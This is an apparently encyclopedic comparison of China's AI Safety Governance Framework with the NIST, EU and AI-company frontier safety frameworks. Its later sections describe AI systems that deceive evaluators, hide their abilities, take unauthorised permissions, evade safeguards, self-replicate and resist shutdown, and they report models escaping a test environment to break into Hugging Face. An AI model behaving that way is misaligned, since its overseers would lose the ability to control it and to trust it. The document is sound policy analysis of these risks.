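# China's AI Safety Governance Framework compared with Western frontier safety frameworks

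## China's first version and the NIST framework (2023 to 2024)

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) released version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 in September 2026. American and European bodies have written documents with a similar purpose, as have AI companies. Comparing them shows how far China and the West worry about the same dangers, and whether they expect the same precautions from developers. The two most important dangers in the comparison are loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

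China's Standardization Administration formed TC260, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The committee drafts technical standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Its framework is guidance rather than law. It uses "should" throughout and attaches no penalties. It may still have indirect influence. In *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, SESEC, a European standardization expert posted to China, called version 1.0 a "toolbox" and expected new Chinese standards to follow it and future AI legislation to draw on it.

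The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". TC260 used "safety" in the framework's English title, while Xinhua's English report on it used "security". The framework therefore covers hacking, data leaks and threats to the state, as well as the accidents an English reader might expect from the title.

A number of Western AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a developer of the most capable models will assess and limit severe risks from them. Many rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply stated safeguards. Version 1.0 is broader. The Western document most similar to it is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government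 agency for measurement and standards.

### Twenty-six risks

TC260 presented version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 at China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou. The official English text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), is under thirty pages long and addresses developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. It lists 13 inherent risks, which are flaws in the technology, and 13 application risks, which are harms from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class for wider effects on society.

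| Class | Group | Risks | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias; weak robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack | Research on explainability; responsible research and development |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection and use; improper or poisoned training data; poor annotation; leaks | Rules on data security and personal information |
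| Inherent | Systems | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply chain | Supply chain security; shared threat information and emergency response |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; confusion of real and fake; leaks by careless users; cyberattacks; flaws passed on through reused models | The same five for every application risk: tiered management, traceable services, training of specialists, education and public supervision, international cooperation |
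| Application | Real-world | Economic and social security; crime; misuse of dual-use items and technologies | As above |
| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare | As above |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide"; challenge to the traditional social order; AI becoming uncontrollable | As above |

TC260 closes the document with a fuller table that also pairs each risk with numbered technical countermeasures. These countermeasures best show what the committee wants done about a particular risk, because the governance measures barely vary between risks. For example, the table lists the same five governance measures for filter bubbles and biological weapons.

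Version 1.0 does not rank risks by severity. Its table gives one line each to careless data annotation and help with nuclear weapons. Within days of the release, the law firm DLA Piper pointed out in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) that the EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, whereas TC260 sorted risks only by kind. A developer with a limited budget can use version 1.0 to identify risks but not to decide which to address first.

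### Weapons misuse in the Chinese text

The framework lists weapons under the misuse of "dual-use" items and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesize, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

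In the closing table, TC260 lists two countermeasures for this risk. Providers should fit a service to its users' actual needs, cut features that people might abuse and keep the system within its preset scope. They should also get better at tracing the end use of their systems, to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 also wants developers to select training data strictly enough to exclude sensitive material on these weapons. It puts that measure under data, and the table links it to poisoned training data and data leakage, not to the weapons entry. A developer who reads the whole document will still find all three measures, which complement each other by limiting the dangerous material the model learns, limiting what the service offers and monitoring how customers use it.

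Two of the three measures depend on the provider controlling the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its provider can neither restrict the service nor trace its end use. Only the exclusion of training data still has an effect after the download, and a determined user could undo some of that effect by training the model further. In version 1.0, TC260 recommends that AI technologies be open source but does not discuss this problem.

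The larger omission is that TC260 does not tell developers to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or what to do about the release if it can. It does tell them to carry out regular safety and security evaluations, use simulated environments and write detailed reports.

### "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future"

The last of the 26 risks will be familiar to readers of Western AI safety literature. TC260 describes AI that acquires outside resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". TC260 lists this risk under ethical risks, after discrimination and the challenge to the traditional social order.

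TC260 lists only one technical countermeasure for this risk: AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency management and control measures. These sectors are government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health. TC260 lists the same countermeasure for risks to social order, which include changing views on employment, fertility and education.

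The safeguard is a poor fit for the danger TC260 describes, because the danger comes from what a model can do, while the safeguard depends on where a customer has installed it. The measure would not cover a model that copied itself out of its developer's servers unless the model reached somewhere like a power grid or a ministry, and an emergency plan would come rather late by then.

Other passages do bear on control. TC260 wants developers to come up with "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", that is, methods for making a model's behavior match human values, and to be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. It wants users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorization and to be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also proposes emergency plans and drills for AI incidents. But in the table the drills belong to flaws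 in systems, and the advice to developers and users does not appear there at all. (The English words "loss of control" occur in the document too, in a passage on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and similar uses, where they mean a malfunction after improper use or an outside attack.)

In 2024, TC260 named an extreme risk plainly but proposed almost nothing specific to address it. The text of version 1.0 does not make clear whether the entry was only symbolic or whether the lack of detail was natural for a first version, given that nobody had solved the problem.

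### Registration above a threshold

One governance measure comes closer to the approach of a frontier safety framework. In section 5.1, TC260 proposes registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in specific industries, and requiring them to have safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance.

This still falls short of a capability threshold. Computing and reasoning capacity measures general power, and a system could pass the cutoff without being useful to a weapons maker. Passing it would lead to registration and a general duty of protection, but not to safeguards against a specific danger. TC260 also gives no figure for the cutoff and does not name who would keep the register.

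DLA Piper read section 5.1 as a proposal to relax China's AI regulation in future. According to the firm, Chinese regulators at the time required assessment and approval for all AI systems, which strictly speaking made every system hosted overseas illegal in China. It understood the proposal to limit this requirement to systems above the threshold or in listed sectors. This reading goes slightly beyond TC260's English text, which refers to registering systems, not approving them. Either way, systems below the threshold and outside the listed sectors would be exempt.

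### NIST's procedure and its twelve risks

NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, after public drafts and workshops. It starts from an organization's routine, whereas TC260's framework starts from dangers. It divides the work into four functions: *govern* (set policies and decide who is responsible for what), *map* (establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might affect), *measure* (test and track the risks identified by mapping) and *manage* (act on those risks). Governing is part of the other three. Because the framework is meant to suit both a bank that buys a chatbot and the laboratory that trained it, it contains little specifically about the most capable models.

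For the comparison with TC260 the more useful document is therefore the companion of July 2024, the Generative AI Profile, which NIST issued under the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). A "profile" applies the four functions to one technology or setting, here to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST wrote it on the instructions of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It lists 12 risks:

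- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation (confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on AI and emotional entanglement with it
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
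- value chain and component integration

A long list of suggested actions follows, each numbered and tagged with the risks it addresses. As in the Chinese text, readers can find the measures for a given risk.

CBRN is first on the list, but NIST was cautious about how serious the risk was. It described what generative AI "may" enable in the future, and cited research in which language models gave only minimally more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. Making and using a biological agent would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure. NIST was more concerned about specialized design tools, AI systems trained on chemical and biological data, and it recommended continued monitoring. All of this describes models from 2024 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about those of 2026.

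NIST's suggested actions are firmer than its assessment of the risks. Before developing highly capable models, an organization should have a test plan and a response policy for periodically checking them for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. It should also set minimum criteria for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment and have a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses unacceptable risk. NIST also suggests independent evaluations, a role for national security professionals and protection for whistleblowers. Its recommendation on training data is weaker than TC260's. NIST recommends a data collection policy that considers the disclosure of CBRN information, while TC260 wants that information excluded from the training data.

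TC260 asserted that AI could greatly lower the barrier to such weapons, but it cited no evidence and didn't ask for tests of whether a given model does so. NIST doubted that current models helped much but asked for the test anyway. The Profile's test, go/no-go criteria and plan to halt are most of the parts of a capability threshold, but the Profile doesn't set the level. Each organization sets its own according to its risk tolerance, and may set none because the whole document is voluntary.

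Loss of control is not among the 12 risks. NIST explains in its introduction to them that it included only risks with an existing base of empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. The closest entry, human-AI configuration, concerns people who trust a system too much. Yet NIST does suggest some measures that one would want against loss of control. Besides the plan to halt development, it suggests protocols to ensure that an organization can deactivate a generative AI system when necessary, an action it tags with information security and value chain risks.

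A company that followed the Profile would thus have a way to switch its model off, but nothing would prompt it to ask whether the model might work around the switch. Version 1.0 would alert the company to that possibility but give it little to do about it in the laboratory. The Profile is the better practical guidance. NIST's rule of evidence was also a reasonable way to keep a first list short, but it doesn't suit dangers that one would like to prevent before the first case, because the evidence comes too late.

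### What only one side lists

Much of the rest overlaps, including bias, falsehoods presented as fact, privacy, intellectual property, disinformation and cyberattacks. The differences mostly reflect the institutions that wrote the lists.

TC260 names threats to "ideological security" from AI-generated content. It lists cognitive warfare, in which AI is used to spread fake news and extremist material or to interfere in another country's internal affairs. DLA Piper took the measures on filtering data and outputs to mean, in practice, that companies should comply with China's content rules. None of NIST's 12 risks corresponds to ideological security. Its information integrity risk covers some of the same material, but there NIST is concerned with whether the public can tell true from false, rather than with which political views people hold.

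TC260 also uses the framework to complain about trade policy. Under supply chain risks, it warns that some governments could cut off chips, software and tools through export restrictions or other "unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, is the obvious candidate. TC260 lists this among the *inherent* risks, which is odd because a foreign government's export policy is not a flaw in an algorithm. Elsewhere in the document, it reminds companies that provide models abroad to comply with export controls. NIST's supply chain entry covers components of unknown or improper origin, a concern that TC260 addresses in its countermeasures rather than in its risk entry.

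NIST lists environmental impacts, citing an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. It also has a separate entry for obscene and abusive imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. TC260 has no entry for either of these, or for homogenization, NIST's word for outputs that are too much alike, for example in style.

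### NIST's documents in late 2026

The January 2023 framework is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST says the White House directed it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. If NIST also applied this instruction to the Profile, it might cut the entries on information integrity, bias and environmental impacts. The first two are among the topics that now appear on both the American and Chinese lists.

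In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure, one of the sectors for which TC260 had wanted emergency controls.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). NIST renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework there under its old name. The new label does not mean that these documents now deal with machines beyond human ability.

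Two publications from November 2026 show where the agency's security work is heading. NIST (2026) is a draft taxonomy of attacks on "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks on their own, and was open for comment until 18 December. A week earlier, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on how organizations should handle incidents, based on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". Unintended actions are closer to loss of control than any of the Profile's 12 risks, though the report deals with what to do after an incident.

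## Version 2.0 and the EU Code of Practice (2025)

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, again during China Cybersecurity Week. According to Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), the committee wrote in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" within a year. It pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to small but capable open-weight models, which made AI much easier to deploy. Two months earlier, the European Union had published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models, so it is a closer match than NIST's documents to version 2.0's treatment of weapons and loss of control.

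### What TC260 added

The new class of derivative risks covers AI's effects on society as a whole. TC260 lists falling demand for labor, emotional dependence on human-like products, and the electricity, land and water that computing centers use. In 2024 only NIST had listed environmental impacts.

Version 2.0 also places loss of control in this class. TC260 says nobody can rule out a sudden "leap" in intelligence, followed by the kind of bid for control described in version 1.0. The leap is new in version 2.0, and it makes the risk harder to manage because tests on today's models would be poor evidence about a model that had just made such a leap.

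The safeguards are also more specific than the emergency measures of version 1.0. TC260 added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that human control comes first in this appendix. Under this principle, developers should build human control into the critical stages of an AI system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker presumably stops a system automatically when it behaves abnormally, while one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand.

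Such switches would help with a malfunctioning system but would do less against a model that replicates itself, since a switch stops only the copies connected to it. A developer would also want to know beforehand whether its model can copy itself or get around a switch. TC260 calls for an "AI safety assessment system", though Sheehan and Singer pointed out that the science of measuring such capabilities is still immature, in China and elsewhere.

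TC260 now warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase refers to control over dangerous knowledge, not over an AI system. Unlike version 1.0, version 2.0 explains how this loss of control could happen: developers train models on broad datasets that may include the basic science of these weapons, and some systems can also retrieve outside documents while answering. Terrorists could use both the training knowledge and the retrieved documents. One proposed countermeasure is again to exclude sensitive material from the training data, but this does not affect what a system retrieves later.

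TC260 also discusses the dangers of open-weight models for the first time. A flaw in one such model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". TC260's countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer called "unsatisfying", is only to ask for better assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Such assessment addresses accidental defects, but not a criminal who downloads a sound model and retrains it for harm.

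Version 1.0 had separate practical guidelines for developers, providers and users, while version 2.0 arranges its advice by stage, from research through deployment and operation to use. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, counts more than 30 measures, including the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, vulnerability checks on outside tools, and activity logs.

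### How risk grading works

Version 2.0 adds what version 1.0 lacked, a way to rank risks by severity. It uses three factors:

1. The level of intelligence, or how capable the system is.
2. The nature of the application, or what people use the system for and in which setting.
3. The scale of the application, or how widely people use it.

The assessor then assigns one of five grades, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Presumably, a film recommender on a small website would get a low grade and a highly autonomous system running a national power grid would get a high one.

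TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the method to their own field, so a health regulator and a financial regulator could grade similar systems differently. SESEC says the purpose is to allow more targeted safety measures. But the framework is only guidance, so a grade creates no duty until a regulator or a standard specifies what a developer of, say, a "major" risk system must do.

The three factors suit finished products better than models, which are the Code's starting point. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody yet knows how many people will use it or for what. A small model specialized in biology might also rank low on general intelligence and scale, yet be more useful to a weapons maker than a popular chatbot.

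### The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code

Independent experts drafted the Code at the European Commission's request. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Act places a model in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission can add a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant to only a small number of providers, whereas version 2.0 offers advice to anyone who builds or uses AI.

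A provider first writes a framework for its models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code with Chinese rules. It explains that the provider must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when its own models might pass the highest tier. The provider must also decide in advance which risks it will accept. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stressed that the provider sets the level of acceptable risk itself but cannot raise it for convenience just before a release.

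The provider then has to look for risks. According to a comparison of safety frameworks by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, it must always assess four: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. For each, it develops scenarios of how harm could occur, models the risk and tests the AI model. The testing should include open-ended exploration, to find behavior that nobody thought to test for. The provider therefore has to assess loss of control in the same way as biological weapons. TC260 describes AI seizing power more vividly than the Code does, but only the Code requires a developer to investigate whether its own model could escape control.

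The provider runs lighter tests during development, at trigger points such as a given amount of training compute, and a full assessment just before release. It compares the model with its tiers and subtracts the effect of any safeguards. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it also leaves a safety margin for gaps in the tests and for users who get around the safeguards. The provider should go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

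The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, but a provider can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one it has already assessed, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluators. The evaluation group METR (2025) included external evaluators in a sample framework it wrote for companies to adapt.

Before placing a model on the market, the provider sends the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. According to the law firm BCLP, the provider must also review its framework at least every 12 months. After release, it must report serious incidents within two days if they cause serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days if they are serious cybersecurity breaches. Other harms have their own deadlines. Reporting an incident does not count as an admission of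 wrongdoing.

### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Article 55 of the AI Act places binding duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk, including companies that refuse to sign the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it in some other way.

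The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

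An incident had shown why the EU might need these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has limited capacity to check the answers, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday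 with a 36-person team* (2026).

### Example: a model that helps novices make a biological weapon

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot to the public in both Europe and China. The model is above the EU's compute threshold. In a trial, people with no training in biology get much further towards a biological weapon with the chatbot than with a search engine.

In Europe, a company that has signed the Code should already have a CBRN tier to compare the result with. If the risk is above the level the company has said it will accept, it must reduce the risk before release. It could filter the training data and retrain the model, train the model to refuse such requests, or at first give access only to vetted users. It would then test again, and if the risk were still too high, it should not release the model.

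Outside evaluators would normally test the model as well, and the AI Office would receive the Model Report before the launch. But the AI Office does not license models, so the company still decides whether to release. A company with a high tolerance for risk could set a lenient tier and honestly report that its model had passed. The Commission would then have to use its own powers to challenge that judgment.

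If the company released the model despite the finding, the Commission could demand information, test the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine the company. The deadlines for incident reports would add little at this stage because they apply to harm that has already happened, not to a worrying test result.

In China, version 2.0 would give the company a clear warning and some sensible advice. The company should have kept sensitive weapons material out of the training data, and it could return to an earlier version of the model. A regulator could use the three factors to grade the service. But version 2.0 has no equivalent of the Code's CBRN tier, above which the company should not release the model, and no penalty for a company that does nothing.

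China's binding rules are separate from the Framework. Under the CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023, the provider of a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. China therefore has an official check where the EU relies on the company's own decision. To pass, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is reliable. Zhang and colleagues concluded that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks, and recommended that regulators make tests for catastrophic risks compulsory. Under the rules they describe, the company could pass the assessment without mentioning its biology trial.

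Chinese regulators might still step in. When the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. They could presumably act as fast over a biological danger they knew about, but they would probably have to discover it themselves, whereas in Europe the company has to report it to the regulator.

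If the company published the model's weights, most of these safeguards would stop working in both Europe and China. Filtering the training data, which both documents recommend, would be the most durable safeguard left.

### From the Chinese framework to standards

The framework's lack of legal force would matter less if TC260 turned its advice into standards that regulators enforce. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with China's state broadcaster, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators can already use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies, even though it is not mandatory. Standards would make that yardstick more precise. TC260 started on them in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, with a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that mapped the existing and future standards needed to implement the framework.

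| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System | Draft of January 2025 | The standards needed to carry out version 1.0 |
| Standard on labeling AI-generated content | Mandatory; in force since September 2025 | Visible labels for users and hidden ones in a file's data |
| Basic requirements for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) | Recommended; in force since November 2025 | Training data, testing before release, monitoring afterwards |
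| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | Guidance; draft of December 2024, final version of September 2025 | Ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity |
| Standard on classifying and grading AI applications | TC260 invited drafters in September 2025 | A formal method for the grading in version 2.0 |

Labeling is the clearest case of advice becoming an obligation. Version 1.0 recommended that services be traceable and warned that people might confuse real and fake content. Within a year, providers had to follow a labeling standard. This supports Sheehan and Singer's expectation that China would turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States would with NIST's.

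The basic requirements for generative AI services are weaker evidence for it. TC260 published an earlier edition in February 2024, before version 1.0 of the framework existed, so the framework cannot be their origin. They still matter because they supply concrete criteria for the security assessments under the Interim Measures. They cover 31 risks, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues saw the requirements' numerical pass marks as a sign that regulators would be willing to set limits based on what a model can do. In a note to its translation of the standard's official text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET doubted that the stricter measures were enforceable, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

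The emergency guidelines come closest to addressing the extreme risks in version 2.0. Under them, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly and review what went wrong. They cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models as well. In October 2025, China's legislature also added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment to the Cybersecurity Law.

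None of the finished documents requires developers to test their models for weapons assistance or loss of control. Zhang and colleagues observed that catastrophic risks have entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. Labeling moved quickly from framework to standard, but labels are easy to add and check, and they serve the state's long-standing interest in controlling online content. A test for biological weapons assistance has none of these advantages, so the speed of the labeling standard is a poor guide to how soon a standard for such testing might follow.

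The grading standard could change this if it attached specific duties to the higher grades. TC260 invited organizations to help draft it ten days after releasing version 2.0. A year later, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still included grading principles in an appendix.

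## Version 3.0 and the AI companies' own frameworks (2026)

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of that year's China Cybersecurity Week. The CAC's Data and Technology Support Center took part in the drafting, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Much of the new material concerns AI models acting on their own, which brings version 3.0 closer than its predecessors to the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But TC260 is still a government committee listing risks and recommending measures for a whole country, while each company explains what it will do about its own models.

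In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones that can then do the same. It asks whether people will still be able to predict and control the technology's speed and direction. In version 2.0, TC260 said only that a sudden leap in intelligence could not be ruled out.

The committee also wants China to "actively study" consensus guidelines on catastrophic risks from AI, and it lists human survival among the interests to protect promptly. This is stronger language than most technical standards bodies use. But studying guidelines does not commit anyone to following them, and the same paragraph makes AI innovation the first priority. The last of the five principles is that AI should always remain under human control. President Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July, according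 to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Misbehavior as a flaw in the model

The new entry most relevant to the comparison is "behavior deviating from expectations". TC260 says a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

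TC260 lists this as an inherent risk, alongside hallucination. Version 1.0 described AI seizing control as an ethical risk that might arise in the future, and version 2.0 classed it as a derivative risk to society as a whole. Version 3.0 keeps escape from human control among the derivative risks, but in arguably the biggest change across the three versions, TC260 now treats the early signs of it as defects in existing models, which makes them the responsibility of whoever trains the model.

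The countermeasures for derivative risks take up only about a page of the Chinese text, compared with about three for application risks. A developer looking for advice on control will probably get more from the parts on models and agents.

TC260 also warns more frankly that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-weight models, and that developers cannot repair every copy after release. In version 2.0, it had worried mostly about flaws spreading from one model to the products built on it. Version 3.0 criticizes closed models too, because their makers design the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. The interviewer in the state broadcaster's conversation with Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models. Like the rest of the framework, these "red lines" are not binding.

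### Agents, robots and autonomous cyberattack

TC260 gives AI agents and robots their own sections for the first time. Agents can use tools such as browsers and email accounts to carry out tasks, so their mistakes have effects outside the chat window. Wen told the broadcaster that this amounted to a "structural shift" in governance, according to the English version China Daily printed as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

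The section on agents covers four weak points:

- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands its instructions, strays from the task or has its goal hijacked.
- **Tools.** Someone tampers with a tool or with the data it returns.
- **Memory.** Stored information becomes distorted, or an intruder corrupts or steals it.

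Most of these are ordinary security problems in a new setting, caused by an outside attacker or a careless administrator. Only the second clearly includes an agent going wrong by itself. For robots, TC260 adds physical harm, for example when a surgical or industrial machine acts on a model's false conclusion and injures someone. It also warns that a failure in one robot could spread through a fleet.

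A separate section covers cyberattacks. TC260 expects AI to let unskilled people mount complex attacks by giving instructions in plain language, and it expects defenses built on fixed rules to fail. It also describes an agent that forms an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate goal, then carries out the attack without human help. In severe cases, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. State Security Minister Chen Yixin also raised concerns the day before the release, writing that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported.

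An appendix on managing agent risk runs to nine pages in Chinese, three times as long as the one on risk grading. It followed a more official document, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, which the CAC issued with China's economic planning agency and industry ministry on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China had treated agents as infrastructure to govern in their own right, rather than as another use of language models.

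The May guidelines tell developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and system vulnerabilities. They also give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. That rule is hard to apply because people use agents to avoid approving every step. A company would have to work out which steps are serious enough to need a person's approval.

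### How the company frameworks work

The three companies' frameworks all use capability thresholds, but they differ in which risks they track, what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and who decides. The safeguards are mostly meant to stop people from misusing the model or stealing its weights.

| Framework | Main risks tracked | What a threshold triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Stronger safeguards and a published argument about the remaining risk | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
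| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (second version, April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (third version, September 2025) | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Tighter security and a review of the case for release | Internal safety councils |

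All three companies track AI that speeds up AI research, the subject of TC260's preface. They differ more on loss of control. Google DeepMind announced the third version of its framework in Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. According to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*, the company strengthened its procedures for models that might resist their operators or a shutdown. It also reviews a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before public launches and large internal deployments. Reviewing internal deployments matters because a model can escape or do damage before any customer has used it.

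OpenAI's April 2025 framework puts deliberate underperformance, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards in a lower tier of "research categories", which the company commits to studying but sets no thresholds for. TC260's new entry on misbehavior covers much of the same behavior, also without thresholds. The Chinese list therefore gives the danger more prominence than OpenAI's framework does.

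Anthropic's policy shows how far a company can change its own rules. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment, separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to publish regular risk reports. Readers can now see more of Anthropic's reasoning, but they have less assurance about what the company will do if that reasoning leads to an unfavorable conclusion.

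American states have begun to limit this freedom. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies still choose their own thresholds but can now face a fine for breaking their published promises. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. Signatories to the EU Code commit to producing much the same document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the Code and existing company policies, so one framework could plausibly serve in both the United States and Europe.

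### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework defined its highest cyber threshold as "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

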